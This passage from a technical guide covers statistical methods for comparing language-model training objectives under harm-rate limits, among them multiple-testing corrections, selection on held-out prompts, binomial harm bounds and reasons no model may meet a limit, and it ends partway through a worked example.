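Statisticians have constructed one-sided bounds that match Holm's decisions. But as long as A's lead is unproven at any limit, the bound for a proven lead is zero, which adds nothing to the decision. A team that wants to report the size of A's lead should use Bonferroni bounds or the next method.

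### Using the correlation between limits

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence, so its bounds are wider than necessary when the estimates rise and fall together. The max-t method measures the dependence by resampling:

1. For every limit, calculate the estimated difference $\hat D_j$ and its standard error $\mathrm{SE}_j$.
2. Draw one bootstrap sample of training runs and prompts, and use the same sample for all the limits.
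3. Recalculate the differences and standard errors from this sample as $\hat D_j^{*}$ and $\mathrm{SE}_j^{*}$, and find the largest value of $(\hat D_j^{*} - \hat D_j)/\mathrm{SE}_j^{*}$ over the limits.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times, and let $q$ be the 95th percentile of the largest values.
5. Set each lower bound to $\hat D_j - q\,\mathrm{SE}_j$.

All the bounds are correct exactly when the largest of the standardised errors, $(\hat D_j - D(c_j))/\mathrm{SE}_j$, is at most $q$. The bootstrap estimates how large that maximum tends to be. This works only because the second step uses the same sample for all limits, since separate samples would destroy the correlation between the errors at different limits.

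With six limits, many training runs and the same correlation between every two estimates, the multipliers are:

| Correlation | Bonferroni | Max-t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.39 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 1.64 |

The advantage of max-t over Bonferroni is small when the tests are moderately correlated and large when they are nearly identical. Frontier comparisons often include nearly identical tests, because the same model can be an objective's best at neighbouring limits. If neither objective's best model changes between limits of 4% and 5%, the two tests are identical. Bonferroni widens every bound to allow for both tests, while max-t effectively counts them as one.

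Like Holm's method, max-t has a version that removes the limits at which a lead has been proven and recalculates $q$ for the rest. This version can find more leads, but its later thresholds do not give simultaneous bounds either. Hemerik reports that on a riboflavin production dataset it rejected 74 null hypotheses, while Holm's method rejected 53.

The bootstrap version is only approximately valid, and five pairs of training runs are too few to estimate the 95th percentile of a maximum reliably. Resampling by flipping signs works better with few pairs. If the two objectives were interchangeable, swapping the labels A and B within a pair of runs would only flip the sign of that pair's differences. Five pairs have $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs, so the smallest p-value a single test can give is 1/32, or 3.1%. Bonferroni requires 0.83% for six limits, so it could never detect a lead. Max-t compares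 the largest observed statistic with the largest one under each of the 32 patterns, so its smallest p-value is also 3.1%, which is significant at the 5% level.

Hemerik gives a similar example that tests ten possible correlations with fuel economy in data on five car models. The smallest p-value was 1/60. Bonferroni multiplies it by ten to give 1/6, which is not significant even at an error rate of 10%, while max-t found two correlations.

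### Closed testing

Holm's method and the stepwise version of max-t are both cases of closed testing. For every non-empty subset of the limits, the team uses an ordinary 5% test of the hypothesis that A leads at none of them. It claims a lead at a limit only if it rejects the hypothesis for every subset that contains that limit. With six limits there are 63 subsets, and each limit belongs to 32 of them.

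The proof resembles the one for the intersection-union test. The limits at which A has no lead form one of the subsets, and the hypothesis for that subset is true. To claim a lead at any of these limits, the team would have to reject that hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Testing the subsets with Bonferroni tests gives Holm's method. Testing them with Simes tests, which can also reject when several p-values are moderately small, gives Hommel's method. Hommel's method finds a lead at four of the six limits in the table. It requires a condition on the dependence between the p-values, but Hemerik considers this condition mild and usually satisfied in practice.

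A team can also use closed testing to give priority to the limits that matter most. If it fixes an order in advance, say 4%, then 6%, then 2%, it can test each limit at the full 5% significance level and stop at the first non-significant result. Any later limits then go untested, so the method suits teams with a clear idea of the limits at which their objective should do better.

### False discoveries

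The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all positives. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/k$, then rejects the null hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. In the table, it finds leads at five limits, as many as with no correction.

Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% is sensible for screening. A laboratory that tries 100 objectives and retests the promising ones may accept that one in twenty of those is a false lead. The standard is much weaker for a claim about a particular comparison. Suppose 90 of 100 comparisons are between a good objective and a much worse one, and the other ten are between equals. The 90 obvious results raise the p-value threshold for the rest to about 4.5%, so the method produces at least one false lead among the ten more than a third of the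 time. The false discovery rate is still far below 5%, because the 90 true results greatly outnumber the false leads.

### Twenty versions of DPO on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, shows how much a correction can change the conclusions of a comparison. Li trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using ordinary DPO and 19 variants, with five seeds each. The outcome was accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, so the results say nothing directly about helpfulness or harm. Li compared each variant with ordinary DPO, which gave 19 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. Four variants had p-values below 0.05:

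| Variant | Difference from DPO | p-value | Passes Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.1 points | 0.013 | No |
| DPOP | +3.9 points | 0.019 | No |
| AlphaPO | −8.1 points | 0.020 | No |
| SimPO | −11.5 points | below 0.0001 | Yes |

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO after the correction, and it was worse. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg methods give the same result. SimPO outscored DPO only in the largest model Li tested, which had 7 billion parameters, by 85.8% to 83.9%. With 3 billion parameters, SimPO scored 6.9% and DPO scored 14.4%.

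Fisher's LSD, a common shortcut, would have given less protection. Researchers using it first test for any difference among the methods and, if the result is significant, compare pairs without correction. This gives only weak control. SimPO's poor result alone could have made the first test significant, leaving the other 18 comparisons uncorrected. If those comparisons were independent and none of the variants in them truly differed from DPO, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60%.

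The tests don't support Li's conclusion that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and that engineers can safely use ordinary DPO. ORPO's lead has a Bonferroni interval from about −2 to +10 points, which includes both no gain and a very large one. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the usual formula gives about 20% without a correction and about 2% with it. The true difference would have to be roughly 8 points for five seeds to give 80% power at the corrected threshold.

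The training software also did not pass the random seeds to the component that orders the data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs. After fixing this, Li retrained a few of the methods with three seeds each. All three runs of the variant IPO scored above all three runs of DPO, by 3.2 points on average. Three runs are few, but the result suggests that some real differences were too small for the main experiment to detect.

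### Fifteen contrasts between reward models

Familywise bounds are less common than corrected p-values, but Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use them in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* to compare objectives for training reward models. Their training data record how strongly one answer is preferable to another, for example 95% instead of simply "better". They trained models with these strengths as originally estimated, averaged within groups, or shuffled within groups. They measured the gap in reward each model left between good and bad answers, and how much its rewards changed after edits such as lengthening an answer or adding a heading.

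The team tested three contrasts for each of five objectives, a family of 15. They used the $0.05/15$ quantile of 50,000 bootstrap draws as the lower bound for each contrast, and a contrast passed only if its bound exceeded 0.01. Setting the threshold above zero rules out effects that are real but tiny. All three contrasts passed under the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Under another objective, DARM, the only contrast that passed was between original and shuffled strengths. Keeping the original strengths preserved larger gaps than shuffling them, by 0.078 on the paper's scale.

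Lin and colleagues resampled both prompts and seeds, but three seeds per objective are too few to support their stated 95% confidence. For DARM, the three gains were 0.023, 0.107 and 0.105, and the two-sided familywise interval starts at 0.0195, just below the worst seed. A bootstrap cannot produce a seed worse than the worst one observed, however extreme the quantile. A lower t-bound computed from the three gains alone is slightly below zero without a correction and about −0.26 with one. The direction of the effect is still credible because it was the same in all 15 combinations of objective and seed.

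### How much power a correction costs

Corrections lower the bounds most when there are few training runs, because the t-distribution then has long tails. For six bounds, Bonferroni raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 2.39 with a very large number of pairs, from 2.13 to 3.96 with five pairs, and from 2.92 to 7.65 with three. In the earlier example with five pairs and an average lead of 2.5 points, the ordinary lower bound was 0.9 points. If that bound were one of six, Bonferroni would reduce it to −0.4 points, and the team could no longer claim a lead there.

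Suppose A's true lead at one limit is 3 points and the lead varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five pairs, the team would detect the lead 86% of the time with an ordinary test and 43% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for six limits. Ten pairs would raise the Bonferroni detection rate to about 94%. Testing at fewer limits would also raise it by lowering the multiplier, which is 3.19 for three limits and five pairs.

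The intersection-union test doesn't require wider bounds, but a single unlucky result is enough to fail it. If A has a 90% chance of passing at each of six limits and the results are independent, it has only a 53% chance of passing at all of them. A good chance of passing overall therefore requires more power at each limit. With a 97% chance at each, the chance of passing at all six is at least 82%, whatever the correlation between results.

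The test can also be far stricter than its nominal level. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, simulated a test, at the 5% level, of whether one prediction model is better than two competitors. They set the models on the boundary of the null hypothesis, where false positives are most likely. When only one competitor was on the boundary and the other was clearly worse, the test gave a false positive in about 5% of samples. When both competitors were on the boundary, the false positive rate was at most 0.3% in any scenario.

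A false positive in the second case required the model to pass both comparisons by chance in the same sample. If the results were independent, this would happen in 0.25% of samples. In these simulations it was usually rarer, because samples that favoured the model over one competitor tended to disfavour it against the other. If Komiyama and Matsuda had reported the two comparisons as separate claims, at least one would have been false in about 10% of samples.

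The clinical simulations by Li and colleagues show the same pattern with six rules for judging a treatment and a nominal level of 2.5%. The test gave false positives 0.6% to 0.8% of the time when the treatment had no effect under any rule, and 2.3% to 2.5% of the time when it lacked an effect under only one. This strictness also reduces power. When the treatment had a strong benefit under all six rules, the test detected it 62% of the time with 150 patients per group, compared with 73% for a test of one preselected rule. With 300 patients per group, the detection rates were 92% and 95%.

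The strictness is probably milder for frontiers than in the simulations with two competitors, because a sample that favours A at one limit tends to favour it at neighbouring limits too.

### What counts as one family

A correction controls false positives only within a family of tests, and no formula determines which tests belong in it. In Li's data, ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is not significant after correction for all 19 variants. If ORPO's inventors had planned a single comparison with DPO and obtained the same scores, the result would have been significant at 5%. Both conclusions are defensible, because the single comparison tests whether a method chosen beforehand beats DPO, while the correction for 19 also allows for the chance that the best of many equal methods looks good.

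Those who prefer small families of comparisons argue that a reader who cares about one comparison shouldn't have to accept a weaker test because the researchers ran others. They add that researchers could avoid any correction by publishing each comparison in a separate paper. The argument for large families is that readers mostly hear about the successes. If a paper contains 20 comparisons of equally good objectives and its abstract mentions only the significant one, the uncorrected 5% is not the risk that the abstract is wrong.

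A workable rule is to put two tests in the same family if either alone would have led the team to make the claim. Suppose a team compares A with B at six limits, on three base models and with two judges. If it would announce a lead in any one of these combinations, the family has 36 members. If it would announce a lead only when all three models and both judges show one at the same limit, the family has six members, because requiring a lead in every case is another intersection-union test. Requiring agreement across judges and base models therefore strengthens the claim without widening the bounds.

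Splitting tests into several families can hide part of the risk of a false positive. Lin and colleagues clearly disclose that they used four families: one of 15 main contrasts, one of 30 tests for differences between objectives, and two of 15 tests for a check on the scale of the rewards. With a 5% risk of at least one false positive in each family, the risk across all four can be as high as 20%.

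### Repeated looks at the data

The number of tests also grows when a team repeats the same comparison as data come in. Suppose it trains five pairs of models, finds no significant lead, trains five more and tests all ten. If the objectives are equally good and each test is one-sided at 5%, the chance of finding a false lead in at least one of the two tests is about 8%. With five tests, each after the same amount of new data, it is about 13%. The chance keeps rising with further tests, and a team that continues indefinitely will eventually find a false lead.

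The simplest way to control the error from checking results repeatedly is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the allowed error rate among them, for example 2.5% at each of two looks. Medical trials use less conservative methods that account for each look reusing the data from earlier ones. A team can also use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability, however long data collection continues. This lets the team stop at any time, but the bounds are looser than one calculated for a single look at the same sample size.

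The correction for repeated looks applies to both halves of the decision rule, unlike the correction for several limits. The proof for the intersection-union test requires the bound at the worst limit to be wrong at most 5% of the time. If the team looks five times and keeps the most favourable answer, this 5% guarantee no longer holds, and A may pass as "no worse" at a limit where it is worse.

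## Choosing a model at each harm limit, and limits that no model meets

The simultaneous bounds above assume that the team has already fixed which setting represents each objective at each harm limit. To choose one without spoiling the test, the team needs two sets of prompts. With a limit of 4%, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run every model from both sweeps on the selection prompts.
2. For each objective, discard the settings with a measured harm rate above a cut-off, which is 4% or slightly less.
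3. Keep the remaining setting with the highest win rate.
4. Run the chosen models on the test prompts, which played no part in the first three steps, and calculate all bounds from those answers alone.

Different wordings of one request belong in the same set, since otherwise the test prompts are not really new. If a chosen model fails in the last step, the team reports the failure rather than trying the second-best setting on the same test prompts, because that would turn them into selection prompts.

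### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an objective has ten settings that all have a true win rate of 55%, and the team compares them on 500 prompts. If 1,500 of the 2,500 squared points of variance are specific to one model's answers, as in the earlier example, the measured rates vary around their shared average with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The highest of the ten rates is on average 2.7 points too high, so it appears to be almost 58%. With three settings, the highest would be only 1.5 points too high. On fresh prompts, the setting chosen in either case would score about 55%.

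Selection also distorts the harm rate. Suppose model X has a true win rate of 52% and a true harm rate of 3%, while Y has 57% and 5%. With a limit of 4% and 500 selection prompts, Y gives 20 harmful answers or fewer in about 18% of samples, and the rule then nearly always picks Y because it is more helpful. The most helpful models are often just over the limit, so the rule favours unsafe models that pass by chance. Whenever the rule picks Y, Y's harm rate on the selection prompts is at most 4%, because the team would otherwise have discarded it.

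A confidence bound computed from the data used to choose the model does not help, because ten models exactly at the limit would have ten chances to pass by luck. Testing only the chosen model on fresh prompts leaves one such chance.

If the claim is about the objective, the team also retrains the chosen setting with new seeds before the test, because fresh prompts do not correct for a lucky training seed.

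### How often choices hold on new data

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, separated selection from testing in this way. The study used activation steering rather than training. Raj added a vector to a model's internal activations while it answered, to make it more or less sycophantic, for example. For each combination of four open models, seven behaviours and two directions, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without reducing accuracy on any of three general benchmarks by more than a fixed limit. Limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points gave 168 choices in total. Raj froze these choices before testing them on new data and did not replace any that failed.

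In 33 cases, the best choice was to leave the model unsteered. On the new data, 92 of the other 135 choices still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and kept accuracy within the allowance. The counts were 9 of 24 with an allowance of 1 point, 40 of 55 with 3 points and 43 of 56 with 5 points.

With the strictest allowance, almost all the failures came from the accuracy constraint. The behaviour still changed in 23 of the 24 cases, but accuracy met the constraint in only 9. Selection hardly inflated the effect on behaviour, which averaged 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the test data across the distinct steered choices. This is probably because the strengths differed widely in their effects, so noise rarely affected which one was selected.

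Many of the failures may have happened even though accuracy fell by no more than 1 point. Raj required a confidence bound to stay within the allowance both times. A choice that only just meets this requirement has about an even chance of meeting it again on a new set of the same size, even if the first estimate was exactly right, and here it had to do so on three benchmarks. Raj also notes that cautious bounds may explain part of the low share.

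### An estimate below the limit and a bound below it

The same caution applies to harm limits. A model that gives 32 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts has a measured harm rate of 1.6%, but this does not show that it meets a 2% limit. The exact upper bound $U$ for $x$ harmful answers to $n$ prompts is the harm rate at which a count of $x$ or lower would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i}\, U^{i}\,(1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

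The lower bound comes from the same calculation for a count of $x$ or higher. With a limit of 2% and 2,000 prompts, there are three possible verdicts:

| Harmful answers | Measured rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.9% | Meets the limit |
| 32 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.1% | Undecided |
| 60 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.7% | Exceeds the limit |

A model passes with at most 29 harmful answers. A model with a true harm rate of 1.5% would pass slightly less than half the time, and the team would need about 6,000 prompts to give it a 90% chance of passing. Even if a model gives no harmful answers, the team needs 149 prompts to show that it meets a 2% limit and almost 3,000 to show that it meets a 0.1% limit.

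Since a model right at the limit nearly always fails the test, the team should aim lower during selection. With a 4% limit and 2,000 test prompts, a model passes with at most 65 harmful answers, or 3.25%. Its chance of passing depends on its true harm rate:

| True harm rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 5% |
| 3.5% | 30% |
| 3.0% | 77% |
| 2.5% | 98% |

A cut-off of about 3% on the selection prompts would be reasonable here. It sacrifices some helpfulness because the team rejects models between 3% and 4% that do meet the limit. A larger test set allows a cut-off closer to the limit. Both objectives should have the same cut-off and the same number of test prompts, so that neither needs a larger margin below the limit.

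When the claim is about a setting, the bound also has to allow for variation between training runs. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, using reinforcement learning with a cap, or budget, on the harm rate during training. With a budget of 10%, three seeds gave harm rates of 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8% on about 1,025 held-out adversarial prompts. The average is 7.5%, but the upper bound from the t-table is 11.5%, so these three runs do not show that the setting meets a 10% limit on average.

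### Fair sweeps

Let $\hat s_A$ and $\hat s_B$ be the settings that the team chose for the two objectives. If both really meet the limit $c$, then

$$h_A(\hat s_A) \le H_A(c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_B(\hat s_B) \le H_B(c)$$

because the search may have missed a better setting. The team tests the difference between the two left-hand sides, but the claim is about $D(c)$, the difference between the right-hand sides. If the search came close to A's best setting and missed B's by 3 points, A gains almost 3 points that it does not deserve. More test prompts can't correct this, so the team has to search equally hard for both objectives.

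Listing the same numbers for both objectives is not enough. Tavory, Bar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem outside language models in *Yielding Fairness*, which compares two families of rules for blocking risky accounts. One family applies a single penalty to all accounts, and the other applies different penalties to two groups of people. At first, the team searched the same list of penalties for both families, although the same number meant a different shift in each, and some of the chosen rules used the largest penalty on the list. The team then put the penalties on a common scale and extended the list until no chosen rule was at the end and two further extensions changed nothing. The average advantage of the group-specific rules was then not statistically significant (p = 0.31 over seven data sources and p = 0.60 over ten). The stronger advantage found earlier depended on the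 shorter list.

Their stopping rule also works for harm limits. If the chosen setting is the last one in the sweep, a better one may be just beyond it. The team should extend the sweep using only selection prompts, and do the same for the other objective if its chosen setting is also the last in its sweep.

Computing power needs similar care. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, proposed a DPO variant that learns from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. It trained on twice as many examples as ordinary DPO, so they also ran the older methods for two passes through the data instead of one. A reward model then judged each method's answers against those of ordinary DPO:

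| Method | Win rate, one pass | Win rate, two passes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a fixed margin | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DPO with margins from ratings | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| DPO weighted by ratings | 53.7% | 59.5% |
| New method | 62.4% | – |

The new method would lead the best older one by 2.9 points if every older method had to use the full compute budget, but by only 1.1 points if each could stop when it does best. An equal-compute comparison should therefore set the same maximum compute for both objectives and include the number of passes in the sweep.

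The team used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method, which is simple but may suit one method better than another. It also tried five sizes for the new method's extra data on a smaller dataset. A fair count of tuning runs includes experiments like these and any earlier versions of the objective that its inventor abandoned.

### What else a β sweep changes

In a sweep over DPO's $\beta$ at a fixed learning rate, drift from the reference model can peak at a middle value. Kruzhilov explains this peak with a simple model. Let $\Delta$ be the margin, which measures how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Suppose training effectively stops once this falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Solving for the margin at that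 point gives

$$\Delta^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

At the start $\Delta$ is zero and the gradient has size $\beta/2$, so training makes no progress when $\beta \le 2\tau$. The margin is largest near $\beta = 4.6\,\tau$ and shrinks for larger values. In Kruzhilov's runs with a plain optimiser, $\tau$ was about 0.0006, so training should make no progress below about $\beta = 0.0012$, and the margin should peak near $\beta = 0.0028$. The formula predicts about 60% of the peak margin at $\beta = 0.01$ and 11% at $\beta = 0.1$.

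If a team lowers $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.0005 under these conditions, the resulting models would at first be further from the reference model, and then close to it again. The last few settings would add almost nothing to the frontier. If the reference model is more harmful than the trained ones, the team might wrongly conclude that a small $\beta$ makes models unsafe, when those models have hardly trained.

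The problem is worse when the two objectives use $\beta$ differently. The variant IPO has the loss $(\Delta - 1/(2\beta))^2$, so its gradient at the start has size $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 10, compared with 0.05 for DPO, so with the same learning rate and a plain optimiser, IPO's first step would be 200 times as large as DPO's. Adaptive optimisers rescale the steps and remove much of this difference, though Kruzhilov still found the dead zone with an adaptive optimiser at very small $\beta$.

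The remedy is to tune the learning rate separately for each objective and, if the budget allows, for each $\beta$. Kruzhilov's rescaled loss does part of this automatically, because it has the same optimum as DPO but no factor of $\beta$ in front of the gradient. The team should also report how far each model drifted from the reference model, so readers can see whether the two sweeps covered a similar range.

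The choice between values of $\beta$ should not depend on the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. A run with a small $\beta$ and a large margin $\Delta$ can have the same loss as one with a large $\beta$ and a small margin. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose drift from the reference model differed several-fold.

### Why no model may meet a limit

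Even a fair sweep can end without a model that the team can show to be below the limit. The outcome is then infeasible, but the reason matters, because most of the possible reasons say little about the objective:

| Cause | Typical sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Too few test prompts | The measured rate is below the limit and its upper bound above | Test on more new prompts |
| Sweep too short or too coarse | The safest model is at the end of the sweep, or harm jumps between neighbouring settings | Add settings |
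| Training stopped early | The harm rate is still falling at the last step | Train for longer |
| Judge flags harmless answers | People disagree with many of the judge's harmful verdicts | Correct or replace the judge |
| Objective cannot get there | Harm levels off above the limit, however long the training and however cautious the setting | Report the limit as out of reach for the settings tried |

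A run from Han's study illustrates an early stop. After every training step, the program adjusted the weight $\lambda$ on harm:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.5\,(\hat g - \varepsilon)$$

Here $\hat g$ is a running estimate of the harm rate and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, so the weight $\lambda$ grows while the model is over budget. With a budget of 5%, the estimate was still 9% after 80 steps, and $\lambda$ was still rising. The harm rate on the held-out prompts was 6.5%, with a lower bound of about 5.3%, so a lack of test prompts does not explain the miss. The rising weight suggested that the run had ended too soon, and Han reports that the 5% budget settled in a run of 120 steps.

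A model's harm rate on the test prompts differs from its training budget, however, because Han chose training prompts on which the starting model only sometimes gave harmful answers. Budgets of 20% and 10% led to harm rates of 12.0% and 7.6% on the test prompts. A team that needs a harm rate below 5% should try several budgets, since 6% may be strict enough, or even 3% may be too loose.

A biased scorer can make a budget impossible to meet. During training, the program compares the budget $\varepsilon$ with the scorer's average, so if the scorer overstates a rate by $b$, a run that settles will have a true rate of $\varepsilon - b$. Han also set a 10% budget for refusals of harmless requests. One open scorer put these refusals at 18% when the labels gave 2%, so meeting the budget would have required a true rate of about −6%. The penalty on refusals kept growing and discouraged the model from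 refusing harmful requests as well. Harm averaged 11.9% over three seeds. After Han corrected the scorer with a few hundred labelled answers, harm fell to 6.1% under the same budgets. A scorer that understates harm can make the harm budget ineffective. When Han artificially lowered the harm scores, the weight on harm returned to zero and the model ended up no safer than without a budget.

The judge in the final test can have the same effect. If it flags 3% of harmless answers, no objective can meet a limit of 2%.

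Han found one more cause, in the training algorithm itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. With harm scores $p_i$, the reward for answer $i$ to a harmful prompt is $1-(1+\lambda)\,p_i$. Standard GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{-(1+\lambda)\,(p_i - \bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,s_p} = -\,\frac{p_i - \bar p}{s_p}$$

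where $\bar p$ and $s_p$ are the average and standard deviation of the harm scores in the group. The weight cancels, so the model trains exactly as if $\lambda$ were zero on these prompts. In three runs $\lambda$ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, and harm averaged 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without any budget. Anyone who saw only the final harm rates could have concluded that a constrained objective does not work, although two other ways of scaling the rewards made the same budget effective.

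### Methods that may return no model

Some selection methods are designed to return no model when none passes. The method by Chittepu and colleagues, whose confidence bound was the example at the start, splits the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. The estimate adds four times the usual confidence margin for a training batch and twice the margin for the later test, which is meant to leave the finished model some room below the threshold. If the upper bound on the safety-test prompts still exceeds the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can go back to the base model.

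The new method was allowed a 10% risk of returning an unsafe model, and it returned none in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the trials were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, which barely supports the claim that the risk is at most 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the method refuses to return a model when it should. In a separate comparison with one run per threshold, the new method met all five safety thresholds, while Safe RLHF, which has no final test, produced unsafe models at the two strictest.

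A run that returns no model counts as safe under the guarantee. The guarantee therefore limits how often the method returns an unsafe model, but not the share of returned models that are unsafe. If every model an objective can produce is slightly over the limit, up to 10% of them will pass such a test, and all of those will be unsafe. A method that never returns a model has a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate means little without the rate at which the method finds no solution.

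In learn-then-test selection, which Farzaneh and Simeone describe, the team tests every candidate setting. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its harm rate is above the limit, and a correction for multiple tests caps the chance of certifying any unsafe setting at 5%. The team can then choose any certified setting without another harm test, or report that there are none. Choosing the setting with the highest measured helpfulness still inflates that measurement, so a comparison of objectives needs fresh prompts to measure helpfulness.

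Whether this is better than splitting the prompts depends on how many answers a team can collect. Suppose it has ten models, 4,000 prompts and a 4% harm limit. If it tests all ten models on every prompt with a Bonferroni correction, a model passes with at most 128 harmful answers, or 3.2%. If it uses half the prompts to choose one model and the other half to test it, the threshold is 3.25%. The two tests are almost equally strict, but the first requires 40,000 answers and the second 22,000. In return, the first can pass any of the ten models, not just one chosen beforehand.

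To test several settings from a sweep, the team can rank them from safest to most harmful on the selection prompts, then test them in that fixed order on fresh prompts. This needs no correction for multiple tests as long as the team stops at the first failure.

In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) apply related tests to choose among 24 combinations of model, system prompt and sampling settings. A candidate's floor is a quality score that at most 10% of its answers fall below, according to three judge models. They use 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each candidate, then check the floors on 2,500 fresh prompts with exact binomial tests and Holm's method, a form of closed testing. The method selects the candidate with the highest certified floor, or no candidate if none reaches a threshold fixed in advance.

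The candidate with the best average score, 82.4 out of 100, ranked only 18th by true floor, at 49.6. The usual StepCOPS choice averaged 78.6 and had a true floor of about 65. Shihab and colleagues also describe a version closer to a harm limit. It picks the candidate with the best average among those whose certified floor is high enough, and uses a baseline named beforehand if there are none.

In 500 repeated trials with the same 24 candidates, StepCOPS returned no model 2.4% of the time. A selector in the style of learn-then-test did so 4.8% of the time, a Bonferroni correction of the same tests 5.6%, and one method with looser bounds 10.8%. All the methods chose from the same candidates, so these differences come from the statistics. A comparison of two objectives should therefore use the same selection method for both, or one may fail to meet a limit only because its test was weaker.

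### Scoring a limit that only one objective meets

When one objective has a model below a limit and the other does not, $D(c)$ has no value. Here are two invented objectives, with the win rate of the best model shown to meet each limit:

| Harm limit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36% | None |
| 1% | 42% | None |
| 2% | 48% | None |
| 4% | 54% | 55% |
| 6% | 57% | 60% |

The result depends on how the team treats the empty cells:

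| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out limits that either objective misses | B leads by 2 points on average |
| Average each objective over the limits it meets | B leads by 10.1 points |
| Give a missed limit a win rate of zero | A leads by 24.4 points |
| Count a met limit as a win over a missed one | A wins at three limits, B at two |

Leaving out the missed limits reverses the result, because it removes the limits at which B fails. Tavory and colleagues leave out such cases in their paired comparisons, recording a family of rules as ineligible if it has no eligible member. This does little damage if such cases are rare and unrelated to the quality of the methods. Missed harm limits are usually related to quality, since an objective misses a limit when its models are too harmful. Averaging each objective over the limits it meets is worse, because every strict limit that A meets and B misses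 then lowers A's average.

Assigning a score of zero when no model meets a limit keeps all the limits in the comparison, but the size of A's lead depends mostly on that arbitrary score. It is better to use the win rate of whatever the operator would use instead. If that is a model that refuses everything and wins 3% of comparisons, A leads by 22.6 points. If it is an older model that meets the limit and wins 40%, A leads by only 0.4 points, and at a limit of 0.5% the operator would do better with the older model than with A.

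Counting a met limit as a win avoids such numbers. Clinical trials use the same idea when they rank death below every other outcome. But the rule ignores how large the differences are, and the winner depends on how many strict limits the team listed. If the list had been 2%, 4% and 6%, B would have won at two of the three limits.

Separate results for each harm limit are more useful to most readers than any single score. Objective A meets all five limits. Objective B meets only the 4% and 6% limits, but it is more helpful than A by 1 point at 4% and 3 points at 6%. An operator who needs a harm rate below 1% would therefore choose A, and one who can accept 6% would choose B. If neither objective meets a limit, that result is reported without a comparison, because two failures do not show that A is no worse than B.

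If the team wants to count B's failure as a win for A, it needs evidence that B's models exceed the limit: the lower bound on the harm rate must be above the limit for every setting tried. Otherwise A could win because the team tested B on too few prompts. With 500 prompts, even a model that gives no harmful answers has an upper bound of 0.6%, so B could not meet the 0.5% limit however safe its models were.

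## A worked comparison from scores to verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A team compares its new training objective A with an established objective B at harm limits of 2%, 5% and 10%. Before training, it publishes a plan that sets a non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points of win rate at every limit and a one-sided error rate of 5%. The plan also specifies a Bonferroni correction over the three limits for any claim that A leads.

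The team chooses a setting for each objective at each limit, using selection prompts. It then retrains every chosen setting with five new seeds, pairs A's runs with B's by seed, and tests the resulting 30 models on new prompts. These are the averages over five runs, with upper bounds for the harm rates in brackets:

| Harm limit | A: harm rate | B: harm rate | A: win rate | B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
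| 2% | 1.4% (1.6%) | 1.5% (1.7%) | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 4.1% (4.7%) | 4.2% (4.8%) | 56.2% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 8.6% (9.7%) | 8.5% (9.8%) | 58.4% | 56.0% |

The team checks the harm rates first. Each upper bound is the average plus 2.132 standard errors. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives this multiplier for a 5% risk and four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs). All six bounds are below their limits, so the team can compare helpfulness. It doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because all six must pass before it makes that comparison.

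### From five pairs of runs to a verdict

A's lead in win rate, in percentage points, differs a good deal between the pairs:

| Pair | 2% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
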